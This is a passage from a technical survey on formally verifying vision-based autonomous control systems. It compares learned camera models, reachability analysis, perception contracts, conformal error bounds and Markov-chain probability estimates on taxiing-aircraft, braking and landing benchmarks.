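Because there are finitely many cells, the last step can verify properties with no end time. Katz and colleagues started from every position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. The set of reachable cells shrank, and after 16 seconds it stopped changing. Every run therefore reaches the area near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there, which is the same kind of property as the drill's ◇[0,T] □[0,∞) Steady. This result came two years after Fulton and colleagues' workshop paper and gave a temporal guarantee for a loop that contains an image-processing network, though the images have 128 pixels and a learned model replaces the camera.

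The latents are harder to interpret than the state. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latent values between −1 and 1, but their first verification results led them to notice strange artefacts in images from the edges of that range. They cut the range to ±0.8 and proved the properties for the narrower range. Removing unrealistic images is sensible, but since the latents have no physical meaning, nobody can say which real conditions were removed too.

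### Errors that accumulate with every decision

Cai and colleagues found two sources of imprecision in this method. Within a step, the verifier combines the range of steering angles with the range of states as if the two were unrelated. Between steps, it replaces the reachable set with every cell the set touches, including parts of those cells that the aircraft cannot reach.

They reduce the first error by analysing the camera model, the controller and the equations of motion as a single function. They reduce the second by unrolling several steps into one large network and converting the result to cells only at the end. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method produced a final set of 661 reachable cells. Using both improvements and unrolling two steps at a time reduced this to 240.

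They also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car makes 20 decisions per second and has to stop before an obstacle. The distance ranges from 0 to 60 metres and the speed from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells.

Without unrolling, the verifier could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 metres away and barely moving. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, and a car at 0.3 m/s moves only 1.5 centimetres per step. But a car that starts at the edge nearest the obstacle enters the next cell in one step. The verifier then has to include every position in the new cell, again up to the edge nearest the obstacle, and the full speed of 0.3 m/s. After about a hundred steps the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the benchmark's car would stop within three centimetres without braking.

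Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more steps made the network too large to verify in practice. Slowing the controller to five decisions per second helped more. It left only 3.5% of all cells undecided, although the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore prefer a controller that performs slightly worse.

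### Control without separate steps

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, part of the same group (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) then went to the opposite extreme and analysed an aircraft whose controller acts continuously. This rules out unrolling because the controller has no discrete steps.

In each cell, they replace the joined network with a linear function of the state plus a bounded error. They simulate runs from the cell, draw a box around the start and end points, enlarge it, and fit the linear function to the network's outputs in the box. They use the largest deviations from the fit as the error bounds. This gives differential equations with bounded uncertainty, which CORA can handle. If CORA's reachable set leaves the box, they enlarge the box and repeat the calculation.

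| Decisions per second | Share of the state space found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, error bounds enlarged by 10% | 83% |

The method avoids the collapse at high frequencies, but the figures for continuous control are not yet proven. They assume that the network never deviates from the linear function by more than the bounds allow. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used network verifiers to check this assumption, but the verifiers gave no answer for about 80% of the cells, even with a 12-hour time limit for α,β-CROWN. In a few cells, the verifiers found deviations about 5% beyond the bounds, so the team enlarged the bounds.

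### One image for each state

Latents reduce precision because the verifier must consider all their values in every state. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) leave them out in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their camera model produces exactly one 96 × 96 greyscale image for each state.

They train the camera model to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller's action. To find these parts, they cover small patches of an image and measure how much the action changes. Pixels in influential patches count more towards the training error. A second term in the training error penalises any difference between the controller's action on the generated image and its action on the real one. On Mountain Car, the task that Ivanov and colleagues verified with exact states, this term reduced the average action error from 0.248 to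 0.018.

The term has a drawback for verification because it fits the camera model to the controller under test. If the controller mishandles real camera images from a short stretch of road that contributed few training pictures, a smooth model may not reproduce those errors, and the proof will then not cover the problem.

Geng and colleagues verify STL formulas by calculating bounds on the satisfaction margin. On four benchmarks, their model's bounds were 1.9 to 69 times closer together than those of a GAN. This is a real gain for the three simple simulated exercises, where each state has only one image. On a road, part of the gain comes from proving less, because the GAN's bounds also cover variation that their deterministic model omits. They acknowledge that large changes in lighting may be a problem for their model.

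When a cell's margin could be positive or negative, the verifier splits the cell, using quick simulations to choose the direction. For each state variable, it cuts the cell in half, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs. It then splits along the variable with the largest total. In CartPole, for example, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, splitting on the cart's speed tightens the bounds because the speed changes where the cart appears in later pictures, even though it hardly affects the pole within the 20 steps of the proof.

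With this rule, the verifier decided 92% of the four-dimensional CartPole problem in 800 seconds, compared with 78% when it halved every variable. On two-second runs of a braking problem with four uncertain quantities, it decided only 44%. Geng and colleagues estimate that 67% to 78% of the imprecision came from the camera model and the controller rather than the equations of motion, and that this share was larger for larger cells.

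### A camera model with a sun

Akinwande and colleagues kept the latents but gave them a physical meaning. Their colour version of the braking benchmark has one latent, the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°. Verifying the model for all values of this latent covers every solar altitude in that range.

Their renderer, the network that produces the image, first turns the state into a coarse 4 × 4 grid with 32 values per square. Three further stages double the resolution until the image has 32 × 32 pixels. The sun enters only near the end, where the renderer changes each value y in a channel to

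(1 + γ(z))·y + β(z).

γ and β are affine functions of the sun's altitude z, and every value in a channel gets the same γ and β. The state therefore determines where things are in the picture, and the sun's altitude determines how bright they look. γ and β are zero at the start of training, so the renderer initially depends only on the state.

This formula multiplies two uncertain quantities, a and b, but verifiers need linear bounds. If a is at least a₀ and b at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, which gives ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀. Similar inequalities bound the product from above.

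The whole renderer has fewer than 29,000 parameters, and training takes about 30 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested it on 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives in CARLA. They then verified the loop with five analyses, applying each later one to what the earlier ones had left open:

1. **Falsification** simulates thousands of runs from each cell. If one of them crashes, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
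2. **Forward analysis** calculates bounds on distance and speed, step by step. It succeeds if the speed certainly reaches zero while the distance is still certainly positive.
3. **Adaptive refinement** divides a cell into as many as 36 pieces, or 144 in three difficult cases, and tightens the bounds for each piece.
4. **Symbolic analysis** unrolls several steps into one calculation, as Cai and colleagues do.
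5. **Backward analysis** starts from the crash. It calculates which states could lead to one in the remaining time and checks that the forward bounds exclude them.

The results for the benchmark's 10,000 cells are:

| | Grey images, Cai and colleagues | Grey images, Akinwande and colleagues | Colour images, Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera model | GAN | the same GAN | renderer with a sun |
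| Proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Shown unsafe | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Undecided | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues say that their procedure resolves the entire grey benchmark, 38% of which the earlier verifier left unresolved, and over 80% of the colour version. The resolved cells include unsafe ones, and the procedure proved 65% of the grey benchmark and 47% of the colour benchmark safe. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided colour cells, and the researchers expect the full colour benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

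The procedure found 35% of the cells unsafe, but most of them would be unsafe even with perfect perception. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. By the same calculation, no controller could avoid a crash in about 32% of the state space.

The proof covers 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. It establishes the STL formula d > 0 U[0,11.9] v ≤ 0, which means the distance stays positive until the car has stopped. It concerns a single stationary obstacle that is always present and never hidden. The camera supplies only the distance, since the controller receives the exact speed as a number.

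Backward analysis proved most of the safe cells, 3,774 of the grey ones and 4,216 of the colour ones. Symbolic analysis proved only three cells in total, and its developers do not know why it helped so little. The developers computed the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim that the proofs are sound against rounding errors.

The colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. The original network uses attention, which calculates how much weight to give each part of the image, and verifiers compute only loose bounds for it. The original is more accurate than its replacement, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres against 38, but it is much harder to verify, at least with current methods. In about ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 10 cells with the original and 120 with the replacement.

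### A sun that may jump twenty times a second

Each simulated drive has a fixed sun, but the proof lets the sun take any altitude at every step. This is conservative for steady light, because the proof also covers every run in which the altitude stays constant. If the procedure proves a cell safe, the cell is therefore safe for every fixed altitude, as far as the renderer is accurate.

Training with a fixed sun does not undermine this. The renderer has no memory, so it always draws the same picture at 20 metres with the sun at 30°, whatever came before. The proof can therefore combine pictures in orders that no training drive contained.

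But a system can be safe for every fixed position of the sun and still fail the proof if the model lets the sun jump between positions. Suppose the stop-sign car brakes when its network first reports the sign, and keeps braking. When the sun is low, the network misses the sign beyond 20 metres, so the first report comes at 20 metres. When the sun is high, the network misses the sign within 20 metres, but the first report comes at 40. The car stops in time in both cases. If the sun is low until the car reaches 20 metres and high from then on, the network never reports the sign and the car drives past it. A sound verifier therefore cannot prove the system safe, although this run never happens on a real road.

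Treating frames as independent can only make the answer more pessimistic here, because the verifier assumes the worst permitted picture in every frame. It could make the probabilistic calculation by Badithela and colleagues optimistic, because that calculation multiplies probabilities.

The same freedom affects what "unsafe" means, because if the falsifier moves the sun during a simulated run, a crash may depend on a jump in the sun's position that cannot occur. This matters for few cells, since most unsafe cells leave too little room for any controller to stop. It probably matters more for the undecided cells and for the amount of computation, because the bounds on braking have to cover the full range of sun positions at every step.

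Making the sun a third state variable would hold it constant, but dividing its altitude into 100 intervals would turn the 10,000 cells into a million. Unrolling takes less computation and solves part of the problem. One shared input sets the sun for all the steps in the unrolled network, which keeps the light steady for a few steps at a time. Cai and colleagues instead add new latents for each step.

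Neither change would help with the sign behind the truck, because none of these controllers has memory. A camera that adjusts its exposure over several frames does have memory, since its next image depends on how bright the last few were, and a model without memory cannot reproduce that.

### A proof about the model and not the camera

Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only the images the camera model can produce. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects their renderer to the camera it replaces. Santa Cruz and Shoukry had earlier raised this objection to learned models because researchers test them only on samples. Their own model has no learned part, but it matches a real camera only if the runway looks like two lines.

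Researchers who train camera models first respond with measurements. For each training picture, Katz and colleagues searched for the most similar image that the generator could produce. This measure helps compare generators, and it revealed one that produced only pictures of the gaps between dashes. But it only shows how well a generator covers pictures the team already had, all from 200 metres of one runway, so it doesn't measure coverage of another runway or of rain.

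Akinwande and colleagues measured errors on pictures from drives not used in training. Their renderer was clearly better than the GANs, but its colour pictures still differed from the simulator's by 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1 (root mean square). That is about 30 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, whereas the certificates for image classifiers covered changes of one to eight steps per pixel. Proving that the controller tolerates any error of that size would close the gap, but such a proof would almost certainly fail.

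Comparing the controller's reactions is more relevant than comparing pixels. Geng and colleagues report an average error of 0.025 in the braking command, which ranges from 0 to 1. Their simulated braking runs with real and generated pictures differ by an average of 4.45% of each state variable's range, only slightly less than the 5.26% for the GAN. These averages can be small even if the two disagree completely in one state, and a proof is supposed to cover that state too.

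A statistical bound on the gap would be stronger. Engineers could start the real car and its model from the same randomly chosen states and record the largest distance between the two runs in each pair. The ranking argument that Lindemann and colleagues use would then bound the distance for a new pair with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the verifier enlarges every reachable set by that bound and the property still holds, a new run of the real car satisfies the property with at least that probability. Geng and colleagues mention this type of bound as future work. The guarantee would then cover most starting states drawn from the same conditions as the tests, rather than every starting state.

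Other statistical methods do not use generated images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces both the camera and the perception network with a table of how often each estimate occurs in each state. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds confidence intervals for such probabilities. These intervals account for the limited number of test images but do not measure the error of a camera model.

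The remaining reply is that results from learned models have transferred to real machines. Akinwande and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues on two-armed robots as evidence that failures found in such models also occur in reality. This supports using the models to search for failures. An engineer can recreate a crash from the model with the real car and see whether it happens. A proof that no crash exists can't be checked this way, because the missing crash may involve something that the model never draws. For example, if no training picture contained the rare sticker on a stop sign, the renderer will probably not produce one for any state or sun position, and the proof will not cover it.

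All the learned models here also imitate a simulator, so even a perfect copy would leave the difference between the simulator and the road.

Proofs add certainty about the states and conditions between the samples that simulation tests. On the grey braking benchmark, Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs from each cell and found 3,463 unsafe cells. Akinwande and colleagues later resolved every cell, using more than a thousand GPU-hours, and found one more. Simulation had classified the other 9,999 cells correctly, but nobody could have known that without the proof.

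A proof carries over to the car if the network's estimate on any real picture is within a known distance of its estimate on the corresponding generated one, even if the generated pictures do not look real. But an engineer who could bound the error on every real picture could put that bound directly into the proof, without the generated pictures.

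## Replacing the perception network by a bound on its errors

An engineer who has a bound on the perception error can leave images out of the proof. The bound is often a perception contract, which gives, for each state, the set of outputs that the perception component may produce. The verifier replaces the camera and the network with this set. The resulting model has a few physical quantities and some uncertainty, and hybrid-system verifiers handle such models well. The hard part is then to show that the real network satisfies the contract.

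### A contract for the stop-sign car

Suppose the perception component reports the distance to the sign, and the contract allows errors of up to 10%. At a true distance of d metres, the report may be anything from 0.9d to 1.1d. The car approaches at 10 m/s and takes a picture every metre. It brakes fully as soon as a report is 14.85 metres or less, and keeps braking.

The car needs 12.5 metres to stop, and it always takes a picture between 13.5 and 12.5 metres from the sign. The report for that picture is at most 1.1 × 13.5 = 14.85 metres, so the car brakes then if it is not braking already. It never starts braking more than 16.5 metres from the sign, because every report from further away exceeds 0.9 × 16.5 = 14.85 metres. The car therefore stops between 0 and 4 metres before the sign.

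This proof covers every sequence of errors within the bound, whether the reports are 10% too long throughout or jump from too long to too short, so it needs no assumption about how errors in successive frames are related. A contract can also be stricter in some states than in others. For a component that reports only labels, it could require "stop sign" between 20 and 19 metres from the sign and allow any label elsewhere.

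*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract by two conditions. Conformance means that the component's real output always lies in the set that the contract gives for the current state. Correctness means that the closed loop satisfies its requirement when the contract replaces the component. If both hold, the real closed loop also satisfies the requirement. A larger set makes conformance easier but correctness harder, so the difficulty is finding a set that achieves both.

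### Starting from what the controller tolerates

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, choose the size of the set so that correctness is certain, and then measure conformance. In their main example, a simulated car keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in an image. Further software turns the markings into the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. They construct the contract as follows:

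1. Divide the states into cells, for example 30 centimetres by 3°.
2. For each cell, run the perception component on at least 300 pictures and fit a linear function that predicts its typical output from the true values. This captures any systematic bias.
3. Use an optimiser to find the smallest deviation from the typical output that could make the car's tracking error grow in the next step. The tracking error combines distance and angle.
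4. Allow every output that deviates by less than this.
5. Put the contract into the C code for the controller and the car's motion, and check the whole program with CBMC, a software verifier.

They then measured how often the component's outputs fell within the permitted set. In the finest division, several cells reached over 90%. But near the lane centre the permitted set shrinks to almost nothing, because only a nearly perfect estimate can keep a tracking error of zero from growing. Hsieh and colleagues regard this as a minor problem, since the car is then in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead. That is a reasonable judgement about driving, but the proof requires that the error never grow, and the real component does not ensure this in those cells. A requirement that lets the error grow slightly near the centre would be a better fit.

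Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the percentages as probabilities of safety. They drew their test images evenly from each cell and from a few kinds of road and lighting, and a real car will not meet these conditions in the same proportions.

### Starting from the errors in the data

Li and colleagues fit the contract to the component's measured errors first and then try to prove correctness. Their algorithm also searches for the conditions in which the proof works:

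1. Choose a target for conformance, such as 90% of samples, a tolerance ε and a permitted probability δ of an unrepresentative sample.
2. Draw n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) random combinations of state and lighting, and run the perception component on each. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is about 34,500.
3. Fit one function to the component's typical output in each state, and a second one to the size of its deviations, so that at least 91% of the samples fall within the contract.
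4. Calculate the reachable set with the contract in the loop. If it stays in the required region, the proof is complete.
5. If the set lies entirely outside the region at some moment, return a counterexample. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states, discard lighting conditions in which the component does badly, and go back to step 2.

The formula for n comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a proportion measured on random samples is far from the true proportion. The inequality applies only if the contract does not depend on the samples, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so the stated guarantee does not strictly follow. The effect may be small with this many samples.

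The team applied the algorithm to a simulated aircraft landing by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds key points of the runway in the image, and geometry then gives the aircraft's position and angles. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had produced a contract that 92.4% of samples met, and a proof of correctness for the lighting conditions it retained. Some of the discarded conditions had nearly normal ambient light, but glare from the sun hid the key points. In simulation, all 30 landings in the retained conditions met the requirement, while 8 out of 10 in the discarded conditions violated it.

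In a second experiment, a drone flew through a series of gates. Its perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues set the conformance target at only 70%. All 20 test flights in the retained fog and lighting conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 in other conditions were unsafe. The algorithm is useful for identifying conditions in which a system should not operate.

The proof does not establish that the system is safe where it should operate, because it requires the estimate in every frame to meet the contract. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates met the contract, which leaves roughly 14 violations per landing on average. One landing left the computed reachable set, although it still met the requirement. The proof doesn't apply to landings with violations, so the evidence that they are safe comes from the simulations. Thirty successes in 30 landings show only that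 the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

### Bounds that vary with the state

Perception errors usually depend on the state. A distant sign covers few pixels, so its estimated distance is less accurate. Under the 10% contract, the stop-sign car's distance estimate may be wrong by up to 4 metres when the sign is 40 metres away, but by only 1.35 metres at 13.5 metres. With a single bound of 4 metres for all distances, the car would have to brake at a reported 17.5 metres and could stop as much as 9 metres before the sign instead of 4.

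*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which Lindemann and colleagues applied to whole runs, to find error bounds that vary with the state. The bound for each region of the state space comes from ranking the errors on calibration images from that region, and it holds for a new image from the same region with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A verifier can then use these bounds to calculate reachable sets.

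Earlier conformal methods calculated an error bound for each time step. Such a bound is loose when different runs are in different states at the same time step, because it has to cover the states where the errors are large. State-dependent bounds are instead calculated for each region of the state space. On Mountain Car, a benchmark with an underpowered car between two hills, they produced significantly smaller reachable sets. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a genetic algorithm, which searches for a good division into regions by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. Its two case studies also show less conservative results than earlier methods. Smaller regions can give tighter bounds, but each region needs enough calibration images.

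A 95% guarantee for one picture can lead to very different guarantees for a whole run. In the stop-sign proof, one correct picture between 13.5 and 12.5 metres is enough to keep the car from overrunning the sign, since braking earlier does no harm. If that picture meets the contract with 95% probability, the car stops in time with at least 95% probability, even if the network is wrong on every other picture.

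But the car avoids braking too early only if none of the 24 or so earlier reports is too short. The probability that the bound fails for at least one picture is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, however the errors are related. Here the sum is 24 × 5% = 120%, so it gives no guarantee. Guaranteeing all 24 pictures with 95% probability this way requires a bound that holds for each picture with about 99.8% probability, which takes at least 479 calibration pictures.

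Calibrating on whole approaches avoids this problem. The engineer finds the largest percentage error in any frame of each recorded approach, ranks these values, and takes the bound from the ranking. With the chosen probability, the bound holds for every frame of a new approach, and 19 recorded approaches are enough for 95%. The new approach must take place under the same conditions and use the same controller, because the controller affects which pictures the camera takes.

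### A bound from the geometry of a sign

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, aim for a bound that holds for every camera position in a given range, with no probability attached. They consider flat objects with a known outline, such as road signs. As in the earlier runway model by Santa Cruz and Shoukry, formulas generate the ideal black-and-white picture from any position. The team trains a network on these pictures to estimate the camera's position and angles, then tests it on a grid of positions. The claimed bound for all positions, including those between grid points, is

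error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two positions that produce identical pictures. L₁ bounds how fast the picture can change as the camera moves, and L₂ bounds how fast the network's estimate can change as the picture changes.

For a sign up to 1.5 metres away, the team tested 1.58 million positions, spaced 50 millimetres and 5° apart. The largest error was 375 millimetres, and the bound was 434 millimetres and 21.8°. For a miniature runway up to 4 metres away, the bound was 2,033 millimetres. These bounds are very loose for these short distances, although the median error for the sign was only 57 millimetres.

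Established geometric methods were usually more accurate than the network, and the best had a median error below 4 millimetres for the sign. But excluding one method that rarely worked, they gave no usable estimate in 14% to 30% of positions, and their angles were sometimes wrong by 66° to 82°. The network always gave an estimate, and its angles were never off by more than 11.5° in this test. Rare large errors matter more than typical ones for a worst-case proof.

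The bound is not yet proven for every position. Santa Cruz and colleagues use L₁ = 1, but a pixel that can only be black or white must jump from one to the other as the camera moves, and a function with jumps has no finite L₁. At a distance of 1 metre, moving the camera sideways by one grid step shifts the sign by about 27 pixels, so neighbouring test pictures can differ considerably. The team also set δ to 0 because no two grid positions produced the same picture, though they explain that positions very close together must produce the same one. Their large random tests used positions from the same grid, so they did not check the space in between. Estimates from real recordings did stay within the bound.

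If this gap were closed, the guarantee would hold in every frame where the sign is fully visible and the real picture differs from the ideal one in only a limited number of pixels. The relation between frames would then not matter. A truck in front of the sign violates both conditions.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability

When no useful worst-case bound exists, a verifier can use the frequency of each error instead. Badithela and colleagues do this by building a Markov chain from the detector's confusion matrix and the controller's response to each label.

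In the example, the road has 65 cells and the car must stop in cell 56, just before the pedestrian. It starts in cell 1 at 10 cells per step and can change its speed by at most one per step. The detector labels the pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15, and as nothing with probability 3/15. The first two labels make the car slow down, and the third makes it speed up.

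At this speed the car must slow down at every step, because even then it travels 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, exactly to cell 56. The label must therefore be "pedestrian" or "object" in the first nine steps and "pedestrian" in the tenth. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, and so wrongly implies that the car usually succeeds.

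*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applies a similar construction to the taxiing aircraft. It divides the distance from the centre line into five bands and the heading into three. On 11,108 test images, the perception network chose the correct distance band in 62% of cases and the correct heading band in 70%.

These averages do not show the most dangerous errors. For the 398 pictures from the outermost band on one side, the network reported the correct band in 25% of cases, the neighbouring band in 36%, and the central band in 38%. In the last case, an aircraft near the edge would behave as if it were in the middle. In the Markov chain, five reports of the central band in a row have a probability of only 0.8%, so the aircraft will probably correct its course soon. But this follows only if the network's errors in successive frames are independent.

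### When one miss makes the next more likely

Suppose a detector misses the stop sign in 5% of frames. The car overruns the sign if the detector misses it in all 28 frames before the deadline. If each miss is followed by another with probability q, the probability of 28 misses in a row is 0.05 × q²⁷.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Probability of 28 misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent frames) | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ |
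| 50% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 80% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 5% |

The detector has the same confusion matrix in every row. At 90%, a typical run of misses lasts ten frames, or one second, which is not an extreme assumption for a sign in bad light. The car then fails in about one of 340 approaches, whereas with independent frames it would practically never fail.

Dependence can also make success more likely. If the label in the pedestrian example stays the same for the whole approach, the car stops correctly whenever that label is "pedestrian". This has a probability of 10/15, or 0.67, compared with 0.089 for independent frames. The pedestrian example requires a suitable label at every step, while the stop-sign deadline requires only one report. Whether independence is a cautious or an optimistic assumption therefore depends on the property.

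The modeller can include this dependence by adding the previous frame's result to the state of the Markov chain, which neither of the two constructions above does. For two labels, this doubles the number of states. The engineer must then use recorded drives, instead of separate photographs, to measure how often each label follows every other label.

Assuming complete dependence between errors on successive frames would also be wrong, since the classifiers that Shankar and colleagues tested were sometimes right on one frame and wrong on a similar neighbouring one.

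One cause of dependence is a condition that lasts for many frames. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate confusion matrices for the taxiing network in bright and dark conditions. In an excerpt covering four of the possible states, the network was right for 91% of the bright pictures and 39% of the dark ones. With a single averaged matrix, a simulated run could switch between bright and dark at every step, so a run entirely in the dark would hardly ever occur.

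Using a separate matrix for each condition reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 1% of frames in nine out of ten approaches and 41% in the tenth, which is dark. The average is again 5%. If frames are independent within each condition, the probability of 28 misses is about 10⁻¹², which is far higher than with a single matrix but still far below the 0.3% in the table. The calculation also leaves out other causes of error that persist across frames. If a sticker prevents the network from ever recognising one sign in a thousand, the probability of 28 misses is at least 0.1%, whatever the lighting.

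The same paper also gives a procedure for runs that pass through several conditions. It sets a permitted failure probability ε for each stretch of the run. An automatic solver then checks whether every probability distribution over states that gives a failure probability of at most ε under each condition leads to another such distribution at the start of the next stretch. If so, a run of n stretches fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, in whatever order the conditions occur. With ε = 0.1%, this is about 1% for ten stretches. If the check fails, the procedure tries a larger ε.

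### Using a contract while the car drives

On the road, the car's software has the report but not the true state, so it can apply the contract in reverse to find the possible true states. Under the 10% contract, a report of 15 metres means that the sign is between 13.6 and 16.7 metres away. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) calls this set of states the preimage of the contract. Its controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states, which for the stop sign means 13.6 metres away. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) used a related idea earlier for safe control.

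Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if the perception component meets the contract and any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps every less risky state safe. Braking meets the second condition, because braking hard enough for a near sign is also enough for a distant one, but steering in general does not. If risk means distance from the lane centre, a left turn can keep a car at the right edge in the lane but take a car near the left edge out of it.

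They tested the correction in the CARLA simulator, on a car that follows another while keeping to its lane. They combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios, and trained a network to learn the preimage from 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states. Without correction, the car was safe in all nine scenarios with clear weather and unsafe in all 45 with bad weather. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

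In the logs of the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the learned preimage, so the theorem did not apply. On separate test data, the preimage contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. The correction substantially improves the performance of a car that otherwise fails in fog and rain, but it does not prove that the car is safe.

Reading a contract backwards also helps with the hidden sign. Suppose the last report before a truck blocks the view is 33 metres, so the true distance is between 30 and 36.7 metres. The sign doesn't move and the car can measure its own movement, so after the car travels another 15 metres, the sign must be between 15 and 21.7 metres away. The software can keep this range in its state and brake in time, and a hybrid-system verifier can prove that it does. The drone's software in the experiment by Li and colleagues similarly uses a model of the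 drone's motion to update its earlier estimates before comparing them with the next image. For a hidden pedestrian, the range would have to grow with every frame, because she may be walking in any direction.

### When the samples do not match the road

Contracts and probabilities estimated from samples can fail in conditions that the samples do not represent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution of states and conditions stays the same in use. A single global bound is particularly vulnerable, because even a new controller can change how often the car is in a difficult state.

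Bounds that depend on the state reduce this problem. If the calibration pictures include enough signs at 40 metres, the bound for that distance still holds when the car starts to see distant signs more often. But within each region of states, new pictures must still come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures. If all the calibration pictures show dry weather, the bounds may fail in rain at every distance.

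Another response is to check the assumption at run time and switch to a safe action if it appears to fail. In the taxiing study, 9,125 of the 11,108 pictures passed a run-time check on the network. But for the outermost band discussed above, the share of correct reports rose only from 25% to 30% among the pictures that passed, so the check did little to reduce one of the most dangerous groups of errors. The aircraft also needs a safe action to take when a picture fails the check, and finding one is easier on the ground than just before landing.

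A contract also lets the car check the network's reports against each other, using the distance driven between them. Suppose the network overestimates every distance by 30%, violating the 10% contract. When the sign is 40 metres away, the network reports 52 metres, which under the contract means the sign is at least 47.3 metres away. After the car has driven 24 metres, at least 23.3 metres should remain. The network now reports 20.8 metres, which under the contract means at most 23.1 metres remain. The two reports cannot both satisfy the contract, and the car detects this with 16 metres left, just in time to stop.

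Such a comparison would not help if the network mistook another sign, 5 metres behind the first, for the one at which the car must stop. Every report would be consistent with the car's movement, but the car would stop too late.
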